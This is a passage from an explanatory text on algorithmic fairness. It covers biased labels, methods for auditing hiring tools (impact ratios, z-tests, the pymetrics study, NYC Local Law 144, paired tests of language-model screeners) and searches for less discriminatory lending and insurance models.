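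Suppose 60% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants reoffended, but the police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The records would then show base rates of 51% and 39%, as ProPublica's do. Suppose also COMPAS scored uncaught reoffenders the same way as caught ones in the same group. Its actual false positive rates would be about 39% for Black defendants and 9% for white defendants, a wider gap than ProPublica reported. Northpointe's defence would also fail, because 90% of the white defendants who scored 5 or more would have reoffended, compared with 73% of the Black ones. These catch rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows how much the defence relies on arrest records.

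In Amsterdam, the implied base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants came from caseworkers' judgements. If the true rate was 47% in both groups and the Dutch labels were correct, caseworkers must have wrongly marked about 24% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. That would be a very large bias, whereas the city's own test found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants. Biased labels could still explain part of the difference.

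A recorded difference may also be accurate but have an unjust cause, such as the gap in family wealth behind some loan defaults. Correcting the labels will not make those base rates equal, so the lender still has to choose a standard.

Equalizing the recorded base rates is not a reliable fix either, because resampling changes how often each label appears without identifying which labels are wrong. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates. The result appeared fair by the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they checked it against data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a trait such as ethnicity.

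## Carrying out a bias audit

An organisation that has chosen a fairness standard then has to check whether its classifier meets that standard. A bias audit is a documented test of whether a classifier's results or errors differ between groups. The organisation may run the test itself or hire an auditor, and sometimes a regulator, journalist or researcher runs one without being asked. Much of the research on bias audits concerns hiring, where auditors usually compare selection rates instead of error rates because employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

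### Setting the scope

The auditor first writes down which decision the audit covers, which version of the tool and which threshold the employer uses, whose applications count, and which groups to compare. Ideally, the auditor does this before seeing any results, because an auditor who can still choose among data sets or models may settle on the ones that look best. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls this "discrimination-hacking".

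An audit that looks at each stage of a selection process separately can miss a gap in the overall result. Suppose an employer screens applicants with a game, then a CV filter, then software that scores a recorded interview. At each stage, minority applicants pass at 90% of the majority's rate, which few auditors would worry about. Over the whole process, they pass at 73% of the majority's rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

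### What each level of access reveals

An auditor who has only a record of past results and each person's group can calculate selection rates, and also error rates if someone has recorded the true outcomes. The journalists who studied the Swedish welfare model worked this way. Such a record can show a gap between groups but not its cause. If a tool recommends 50% of men and 30% of women, the auditor can't tell whether it marks down graduates of women's colleges or fewer of the women had the required licence. The auditor also can't tell which of the rejected women the tool would have recommended without such a penalty.

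An auditor who can submit cases and read the scores can run experiments. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, scores each applicant twice, the second time with the protected characteristics and their known proxies set to the advantaged group's values. If the decision changes, those inputs determined it. Barach tested this on American census data, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for being put forward for a job. With 5% of decisions reviewed, this method found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership.

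These figures are less impressive than they sound because Barach defined a harmed person as someone whose result changes in this same test. The method also misses any proxy that the auditor didn't list. Correcting the flagged decisions only narrowed the gap between groups, because inputs that Barach had classed as merit also carried information about group membership. An auditor also can't learn from queries what the model was trained to predict or whether its labels were any good.

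An auditor needs the model's documentation and training data for a bias audit. Training data without the labels are not enough to compare error rates, as Lighthouse Reports found in Rotterdam. An auditor should therefore ask for specific items (results, group membership, outcomes, labels and the ability to run test cases) and not just for "full access". These items don't show how staff use the scores, so someone also has to watch the staff work.

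### Choosing the unit of analysis

The same results can look fair or unfair depending on whether the auditor groups them by job, by employer or across all of a vendor's customers. For example, an employer might use one tool to screen applicants for warehouse and finance jobs. The impact ratio in the table is the less selected group's selection rate divided by the more selected group's.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
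|---|---|---|---|
| **Warehouse** | 160 of 200 (80%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.63 (against white applicants) |
| **Finance** | 40 of 200 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.40 (against Black applicants) |
| **Both** | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

The overall ratio is perfect, although the tool steers Black applicants towards the warehouse and away from finance.

Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a racial gap that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose the tool selects 10% of finance applicants and 80% of warehouse applicants, whatever their race. If 300 of 400 Black applicants want finance jobs but only 100 of 400 white applicants do, the overall selection rates are 27.5% for Black applicants and 62.5% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.44. The auditor should first analyze each job separately, because applicants compete within a job, and then add up the results to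 see how many people they affect.

### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

The usual American test for whether a gap is large is the four-fifths rule, which flags impact ratios below 0.8. It comes from guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls the test "merely a rule of thumb" and now plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

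The rule ignores the number of applicants. If a tool selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but two different decisions would have removed the gap. Auditors therefore also test whether chance could explain the difference, usually with a two-proportion z-test. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants, and *p* the selection rate for both groups together. Then

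*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

If the tool treated both groups alike, *z* would be beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time. For the finance jobs, *p* is 140/400, or 0.35, so

*z* = 0.30 / √(0.35 × 0.65 × 0.01) = 6.3,

which chance would almost never produce. For the ten men and ten women, *z* is only 0.9.

A small gap can produce a large *z* when the groups are large. If a tool selects 52% of 50,000 men and 50% of 50,000 women, *z* is again 6.3, but the impact ratio is 0.96. Auditors therefore often require both a ratio below 0.8 and a *z* of at least 1.96 before flagging a gap. They can still miss a serious gap when nearly everyone passes. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, although members of the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

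### A study of 4.2 million applications

Hiring vendors have often reported combined results for all their customers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, showed what this can conceal. They obtained data from pymetrics, a company whose clients asked job applicants to play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, so employers were unlikely to look at anyone who wasn't recommended.

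The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest of these rates is 90% of the highest, so the models pass the four-fifths rule overall. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

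Bommasani and colleagues then separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had given their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if it failed both the four-fifths rule and the z-test.

| | Positions tested | Adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests | Share of the group's applications sent to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
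| **Black** | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| **Asian** | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| **Hispanic** | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| **White** | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

About 40,000 applications from Black people went to the 82 positions. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of them would have gone forward, or 29 in every hundred. At that rate, 29,320 more Asian applicants would also have gone forward. Gaps between the sexes were rare, with 17 positions showing adverse impact against women and one against men.

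The correction in the table is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false alarms that come from running hundreds of tests. The auditor lists the tests from the smallest *p*-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large) to the largest. The auditor then compares the first *p*-value with 0.05 × 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests, the second with 0.05 × 2/*m*, and so on. The last test whose *p*-value is within its limit counts as a finding, as do all the tests before it. With five tests and *p*-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count as findings. Without the correction, the fourth would count too. The procedure is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the findings, which would be about four of the 82 positions. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected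 figures may still matter to an enforcement agency, which can choose which employers to investigate.

The result is surprising because the games contain no names or other overt signs of race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. In a study funded by pymetrics, outside researchers had inspected seven of its models and found that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The result may have occurred because the people who applied for a position differed from those on whom pymetrics had tested the model.

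#### Rejection by every employer

When many employers buy from one vendor, they may all reject the same applicant. The study found 42 models used by more than one employer, so an applicant rejected by one employer would also be rejected by the others using the same model. Even where the models differed, they used many of the same games. Pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect their applications throughout that period.

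Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected by all of them, which is only about 20 people. The study's own comparison, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

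A shared vendor is only one possible reason for an excess of applicants rejected everywhere. Suppose that employers decided independently, but half the applicants were strong and had a 20% chance of rejection each time, while the other half were weak and had a 63.6% chance. The average would still be 41.8%, and about 8% of those who applied to four positions would be rejected by all of them. Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this with an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections there matched the pattern for independent decisions, but the experimenters had made the applications about equally appealing, so there were no weak applicants to be rejected everywhere. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the excess at pymetrics came from sharing a vendor.

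A model always gives the same output for the same inputs, so the study could also estimate what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. The company scored a random sample of applicants on 495 models and returned results for 939 applicants, each of whom was recommended by at least 52 models. Nobody applies for 495 jobs, so the study also ran the analysis using only models that shared applicants with the ones each person had actually faced. People would have had to apply to 25 of these to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. The figure of 25 is rough because 0.1% of 939 people is about one person.

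#### Limits of the study

The data end in 2022 and come from one vendor that assessed applicants with games, so they are weak evidence about CV screening or current language models. About 60% of applicants did not give their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this led them to undercount the affected applications and positions, but it could have moved the ratio for any one position in either direction. They also had no measure of job performance, so they can't tell whether the models chose good workers or whether a fairer model would have chosen equally good ones. American law does not require such evidence to open an investigation, but an employer would need it to defend the tool.

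Other researchers cannot simply recheck the figures, because the contract with pymetrics barred the team from sharing the data and required them to delete it when their access ended in December 2025. The terms were otherwise good, since the company had 30 days to review the paper and could remove only confidential information.

### Reporting and follow-up

An outside reader should be able to repeat the calculations in an audit report. This requires the number of applicants and selections in each group for each job, the number of applicants whose group is unknown, the threshold, the version of the tool, the dates and source of the data, and every test the auditor ran, including those that found no disparity. The report should also state who paid for the audit and what access the auditor had.

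Before the audit, the organisation should decide who will act on a bad result and by when. A sensible first step is to repeat the failed test on new applicants while a person reviews those the tool rejects. Vendors can also prepare for a bad result. Under the pymetrics contract, for example, if the researchers reported negative findings, the company could start repairs at once and have its efforts described in the publication.

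### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to make employers publish audits of hiring tools. The *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection dates enforcement from 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify applicants. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't have to cover disability or age, although age is the subject of *Mobley v. Workday*, a major American lawsuit over screening software. The law sets no passing score, so an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes the figure.

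For tools that produce a score, the law bases the impact ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher threshold. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, and that includes 15% of the men and 5% of the women, the impact ratio for actual interviews is 0.33.

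Employers have a lot of discretion over whether New York City's AI hiring law covers them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can decide that its recruiters weigh the score and the CV equally, and publish nothing. Outsiders then can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law, the situation that gave Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) its title.

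Gerchick and colleagues spent over a year searching for published audits and found 116 of them, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Over half the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Other findings make even the good results hard to trust:

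- The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. The audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some of the same results.
- When there is too little real data, an auditor may use "test data" instead. At least one generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which reveals nothing about the tool.
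- In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could really have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure would be 28%.
- Some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the old results disappeared.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits in a standard format to a public archive run by the enforcing agency. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance should distinguish results for single positions from pooled results, since its example appears to combine them all.

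The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the recommendations. By November 2026 its consumer agency had a larger budget and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to inventory their hiring tools. Tougher enforcement would probably produce more audits, but it can't fix the pooled data or the median rule, because the law permits both.

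### Paired tests

Comparing selection rates means comparing different people, so an employer can always reply that one group was less qualified. A paired test avoids this by submitting the same application twice and changing only one signal of group membership, such as the name. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers matched CVs, and those with white-sounding names received more replies than those with Black-sounding names. Testing software this way is much faster, because an auditor who can query the tool can run thousands of pairs in a day.

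The analysis uses only the pairs whose results differ. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 CVs in two versions. In 930 pairs both versions get the same result, in 45 only the version with the white-sounding name is selected, and in 25 only the version with the Black-sounding name. McNemar's test divides the difference between the last two numbers by the square root of their sum:

*z* = (45 − 25) / √(45 + 25) = 2.4.

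The gap is statistically significant. If the tool selected 500 CVs in both versions, the overall selection rates would be 54.5% and 52.5%. A z-test on two separate groups with those rates would give a z-score of only 0.9, and the impact ratio would be 0.96. The paired test can therefore detect a small bias that an audit of selection rates would miss.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They had language models write CVs for 100 invented candidates, then produce versions that signalled a different sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. Their matching software ranked every version against job descriptions. Changes in scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within the limits the researchers had set, but a few measures of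 ranking were borderline. One of these was for the neutral CVs, which contained no added signal, so it can't be evidence of bias. An auditor using this method should check by hand that the language model hasn't made a candidate sound less qualified while changing the signal.

A paired test detects only whether a tool reacts to the signal that the auditor changes. If a tool rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment, it may exclude many more mothers than fathers, but a CV with that gap fails whether it has a man's or a woman's name. Similarly, changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the predictions of the American hospital model that predicted costs, because race was not an input. To find such effects, auditors need to compare selection rates between groups.

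### Tests of language models that screen people

Paired tests of language models have given conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several earlier tests. One, with more than 750,000 prompts, found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured white female-sounding names. In another, models writing hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but the result depended on how the researchers worded the prompt. The 2025 lending experiment that varied the applicant's university also found differences.

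*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran 24,024 pairs of applications through each of 14 models released over three years, and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between older and newer models. Only one model favoured white-sounding names, and it also favoured men's names. Models that favoured Black-sounding names tended to favour women's names too.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable bias. They changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care, and published their 36 planned comparisons in advance. None remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the demographic group did.

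The result of a bias audit could depend on whether the model is asked to rate CVs or rank them. A model that separately rates two versions of a CV with different names may give both 7 out of 10, and so show no bias. If it has to put one first, it can't declare a tie, and a slight preference for one kind of name may decide every close case. An employer whose software ranks applicants therefore learns little from a test based on ratings.

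Together, these studies don't support a general claim that language models favour any particular group. They suggest that an employer should test the exact model, prompt and format it uses, and test again when the vendor changes the model. An audit remains valid for a year under Local Law 144, but a vendor may replace the model several times in that period.

Removing names from CVs does not reliably prevent bias. The pain-management study cites research in which nine models with downloadable weights could infer applicants' demographic identity from the prose of anonymised CVs, and other research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Auditors can reduce this risk by using real applications, with permission, and changing them as little as possible.

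### Whether an audit can certify the wrong goal

A tool can pass all these tests and still be a bad way to make decisions. A coin toss, for example, selects equal shares of every group regardless of applicants' names. The pymetrics models were designed to identify people who played games the way a firm's current employees did. Even a perfect audit result, with impact ratios of 1.0 for every position, would not have shown whether such people were good at the job. Critics call the use of audits to make a questionable system look respectable "audit washing". Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor's claim that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

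Selection rates don't depend on the model's target, so comparing them exposes unequal results even when the designer chose the wrong target, as long as the groups have similar needs or qualifications. This comparison would have failed at the hospital. Black patients were 12% of the patients there but 17.7% of those put forward automatically, so an auditor comparing selection rates would have concluded that the model favoured them, although they were sicker than White patients with the same score.

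Another reply is that an audit is only the first stage of an inquiry. Since *Griggs*, American employers have had to show that a test with a disparate impact is related to the job. But this requirement doesn't apply when an audit finds no disparate impact, so an employer need not justify a useless tool that selects equal shares of every group.

A better audit would also examine the tool's goal. The auditor would record why the organisation chose its target and check the scores against a measure that the model was not trained on, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients' illnesses. An employer could hire a few randomly chosen applicants whom the tool had rejected and compare their work with that of the people it recommended. This takes more time and access than calculating impact ratios, and small employers may not hire enough people to learn anything from it. An auditor who can't do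 it should at least give the report a title that describes only what was measured, such as "Selection rates by race and sex for warehouse applicants, 2026", without the word "fair".

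## Finding a less discriminatory model

When a bias audit finds a disparity, the organisation should first check whether the target or the labels caused it. The target was the cause at the hospital whose model predicted costs instead of illness. If both are sound, the organisation can try to repair the model by removing variables, reweighting the training data, changing the training procedure or moving the threshold. It can also train many models and choose one that is about as accurate but treats groups more equally. American lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative, and a company that refuses to adopt one may be liable for disparate impact.

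### Removing variables

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about fairness testing at American lenders. The usual remedy was "drop-one" analysis, in which a lender removes one input at a time, retrains the model and checks whether the gap between groups has narrowed.

Drop-one analysis works for a scorecard with a dozen lines, but in a model with thousands of inputs, others can supply the same information as the one removed. In the earlier example, an applicant's district and grocer together raised the probability that the applicant belonged to a minority from 10% to 84%. Without the district, the grocer alone gives 47%, but any other clue as strong as the district brings it back to 84%. Removing interchangeable proxies one at a time will therefore make each of them look harmless. One interviewee called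 drop-one "an old school method" that no longer works.

Removing a variable can also hurt the group the removal was meant to help. If a record of on-time rent payments distinguishes reliable minority applicants from risky ones, a model without it will refuse more of the reliable ones. Sometimes replacing the variable is better. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, give the example of gross income, which puts older applicants at a disadvantage because it ignores differences in tax rates. A lender can correct for this by counting untaxed income as worth more than the same amount of taxed income.

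### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others in training, so that group membership no longer predicts the label. Each case gets the weight

*w* = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label),

which is the share of such cases there would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by their actual share. Suppose an employer has records of 100 past applicants. Of the 60 in group A, 30 have the label "suitable", as do 10 of the 40 in group B.

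| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A, suitable** | 30 | 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8 | 24 |
| **Group A, unsuitable** | 30 | 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1.2 | 36 |
| **Group B, suitable** | 10 | 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6 | 16 |
| **Group B, unsuitable** | 30 | 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 0.8 | 24 |

Before weighting, 50% of group A and 25% of group B were suitable. After weighting, the figure is 40% in both.

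A model trained on the weighted data may still select the groups at different rates. Suppose every suitable applicant in the records had a certain diploma and no unsuitable one did. The model will still learn to select everyone with the diploma, which means 50% of group A and 25% of group B, as before. Reweighting has the most effect where the other inputs predict the label poorly and the model was relying on proxies for the group.

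When reweighting has an effect, it distorts the scores. The weights double the odds of suitability in group B, so if the inputs reveal that an applicant belongs to group B, a true probability of 50% becomes a score of 67%. The employer therefore has to recheck its threshold. Reweighting also balances only the groups the designer thought of, and in Amsterdam it widened the gap between parents and other applicants.

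### Adding a fairness constraint to training

A designer can also make the training program reduce the gap directly. Instead of minimising only the prediction error, the program minimises

error + λ × |*s*₁ − *s*₂|,

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates and λ is a number that the designer chooses. Suppose one model has an error of 0.300 and a gap of 0.12, while another has an error of 0.305 and a gap of 0.06. With λ at 0 the program prefers the first. With λ at 0.1 the totals are 0.312 and 0.311, so it prefers the second. Other versions set a hard limit on the gap.

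The program may close the gap by selecting fewer people from the favoured group, which helps nobody in the other. Gillis and colleagues also note that many methods replace the real gap and error with smoother approximations that are easier to minimise, and so miss better models. Other methods produce a set of models and pick one at random for each decision. A lender could hardly use such a set, because a refused applicant could apply again. With a 30% chance of approval each time, five applications would give an 83% chance of a loan.

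### Changing thresholds

The hypothetical lender refuses applicants whose risk of default is above 20%, the point at which it breaks even. If it raised the limit to 25% for minority applicants, the extra borrowers would have an average risk of about 22.5%, and each would cost the lender an average of about an eighth of the profit on a repaid loan (0.225 × 4 − 0.775). The change would be certain to increase minority approvals and would cost the lender little.

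However, the lender would have to know each applicant's ethnicity, and approving a minority applicant with a risk of 23% while refusing a majority applicant with the same risk is clear disparate treatment. Raising the limit for everyone avoids this, but it narrows the gap only if a larger share of minority applicants than of majority applicants have scores between 20% and 25%. Either way, the lender makes more loans that end in default, which can harm the borrowers too.

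### Equally accurate models that disagree

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) point out in *Model Multiplicity* that most prediction tasks have many possible models with practically the same accuracy that differ in how they work or whom they select. This makes a different remedy possible. The models may use different inputs or be of different types, but even two runs of the same program can produce different models, because training usually involves random numbers.

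Suppose the lender trains its model again from a different random start. Each version refuses 160 of the same 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and earns the same profit. The two versions have 120 refusals in common, so 80 people would get a loan from one version but not the other. If the first wrongly refuses 40 minority applicants and the second 25, the lender can choose the second without losing profit, but it would not have known this if it had trained only the first.

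*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves that when groups repay at different rates, narrowing the gap in their approval rates must reduce profit only if the lender's model is already extremely accurate. Suppose that 475 of 500 applicants in one group would repay, and 425 of 500 in the other. A lender with perfect foresight would approve all 900 and have a gap of ten percentage points. It could close the gap by turning away 50 good borrowers from the first group, which would leave 850 good loans and 94% of the greatest possible profit. The lender's real model earns, after losses, the same profit as 640 repaid loans, or 71% of the maximum. A different selection of borrowers could therefore be both fairer and more profitable than the real model's.

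The proof refutes the claim that different base rates alone justify a particular gap, but the lender can't use it to find those borrowers, because nobody has perfect foresight. Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a lender that knows the population fully can efficiently find a model as close to the least discriminatory one as it likes.

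### What searches have found

Laufer and colleagues tried the simplest kind of search: they trained 100 versions of a model, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, then tested it on another. On Adult, a standard set of American census records, the models predicted who earned more than $50,000. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100. Utility is the share of actual positives the model catches, minus a weighted share of false positives.

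| Model | What changed between versions | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility (points) | How often the search chose the truly best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | −1.1 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |
| Random forest | Random numbers | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |

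The reductions are real but small, and for logistic regression the search lost some utility. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search did not significantly reduce it. The last column shows that even an honest search often discards a model that would have had a smaller gap on new people. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue against punishing a company merely because it considered and rejected such a model.

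In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) found more variation when they retrained three types of model thousands of times on data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between versions of the same model, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. The main exception was random forests on New York mortgage data, where choosing the version with the smallest gap could reduce accuracy by about 5%. Training about four million models cost an estimated $165.

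These models were trained on samples of only 3,000 people. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to vary less, so a bank may have less to gain from searching. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative almost always exists when a model has a disparate impact. The experiments support searching for one, but not assuming that the search will find a large improvement.

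#### When to stop

Lenders have complained that a search could go on forever. Hays and colleagues offer a stopping rule. After *t* models, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most

1 − (1 + (*t* − 1)/α)^(−1/(*t* − 1)),

where α is the accepted risk that this limit is wrong. With α at 0.05, the limit after 100 models is 7.4%. If the best model so far has a gap of ten points, the next can improve on it by ten points at most, so the average gain from training it is no more than 0.74 points. After 1,000 models this falls to 0.1 points. The lender can stop when the gain is no longer worth the cost, and show the calculation to a court. The rule is cautious. In the experiments, the real gain was down to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models.

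The rule covers only more versions from the same training procedure, so a lender could satisfy it and still miss a better model that uses different data. Gillis and colleagues get a firmer answer, but only for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. Their program either finds a linear model with a smaller gap or proves that none exists. The new model must not refuse more good borrowers or accept more defaulters than the old one. This is stricter than requiring equal accuracy, because a model that accepted 40 more good borrowers and 40 more defaulters would be just as accurate, but would cost the hypothetical lender as much as it earns on 120 repaid loans.

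A model found by such a search also has to work on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues show that someone could easily cheat with a model that approves exactly the people known to have repaid in the old data, and everyone in the new data. The model would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but it would be useless for choosing whom to approve. A court comparing two models therefore has to judge which would work on applicants outside the existing data.

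### How lenders search

Interviewees told Black, Bogen and colleagues that a few lenders train thousands of models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% to 2% of the best. Others accept no loss in performance. One vendor had heard modellers argue that a difference of 0.000001 on a standard accuracy measure was meaningful. Another interviewee pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, so they could hardly reject a smaller loss that would reduce a disparity.

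*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three tests that lenders use to decide whether an alternative is good enough. It may have to be within one or two percentage points of the current model, within the current model's margin of error, or better than an earlier model the lender used. The choice of test can determine whether an alternative qualifies. Suppose the current model is 90% accurate on 10,000 test loans, which gives a margin of error of about 0.6 points, and its predecessor was 86% accurate. An alternative with 88.5% accuracy is within two points of the current model and better than the predecessor, but it falls outside the margin of error. The comparison with the earlier model seems the hardest for a lender to dismiss, since the lender ran its business on that model.

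Many lenders also keep data on race away from the people who build models. One engineer described modellers who had to change a model without seeing the analysis that had found the disparity. Even when a search succeeds, executives can decide that the fairer model isn't worth the cost.

The interviews don't show how common each practice is and did not include small lenders. But participants agreed that they did this work mainly because regulators examined it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate impact from its main lending regulation, so lenders have less reason to search.

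*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) warns that a vendor facing an audit could search equally accurate models for the one whose results suit it best. Keeping a record of every model trained and testing the final choice on data the vendor has never seen would make this harder.

### Refusals that another model would reverse

The lender's two versions disagree on 80 applicants, whose results depend on a random number. Black, Raghavan and Barocas ask why anyone should have to accept a refusal when an equally accurate model would have approved them. They distinguish this from a lottery, in which an organisation deliberately leaves a choice to chance, whereas the lender may not know that it made a choice.

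Models with equally small gaps may refuse different people, so choosing the model with the smallest gap can still leave an applicant's result to chance. The lender could instead train 100 good models and compare their answers. If 98 refuse an applicant, the refusal doesn't depend much on chance. If 55 do, the lender could collect more information or ask a person to decide. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) recommends a similar use of agreement between models in medicine.

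That paper also found that larger models disagreed less when they were more accurate. Black, Raghavan and Barocas had argued that disagreement can increase with accuracy, because a complex model has more places where a small change in training can alter the result. Both can be right, because high accuracy limits disagreement, but two simple models may make the same mistakes and so hardly disagree. Two models that are each wrong about 5% of people, for example, can disagree on at most 10%.

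In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues doubt that choosing among equally good models will make decisions as fair as its supporters promise. One reason is that all of these models may rate the same qualified people as high-risk. Helping those people requires better data or a different outcome for the models to predict.

### Proxies in insurance pricing

In insurance, it can be hard to decide whether a variable is a legitimate predictor or a stand-in for a group. Suppose an insurer charges customers with low credit scores more because these customers make larger claims on average. In group A, 20 of 100 customers have low scores, and in group B, 60 of 100 do. The table gives the average claims per customer under two possible explanations (all figures are invented).

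| | Score predicts claims in both groups | Score only reveals the group |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high score | $900 | $900 |
| Group A, low score | $1,100 | $900 |
| Group B, high score | $900 | $1,100 |
| Group B, low score | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| **All high scores** | **$900** | **$967** |
| **All low scores** | **$1,100** | **$1,050** |

An insurer that looks only at the last two rows will find that low scores are associated with larger claims under either explanation. But in the right-hand column, the score predicts claims only because more members of group B have low scores. Prince and Schwarcz, whom Sandy and colleagues cite, call this proxy discrimination, where a neutral practice is useful at least partly because it has a disparate impact. Using the score also misprices individuals. For example, a low-score customer in group A pays $1,050 but costs the insurer $900.

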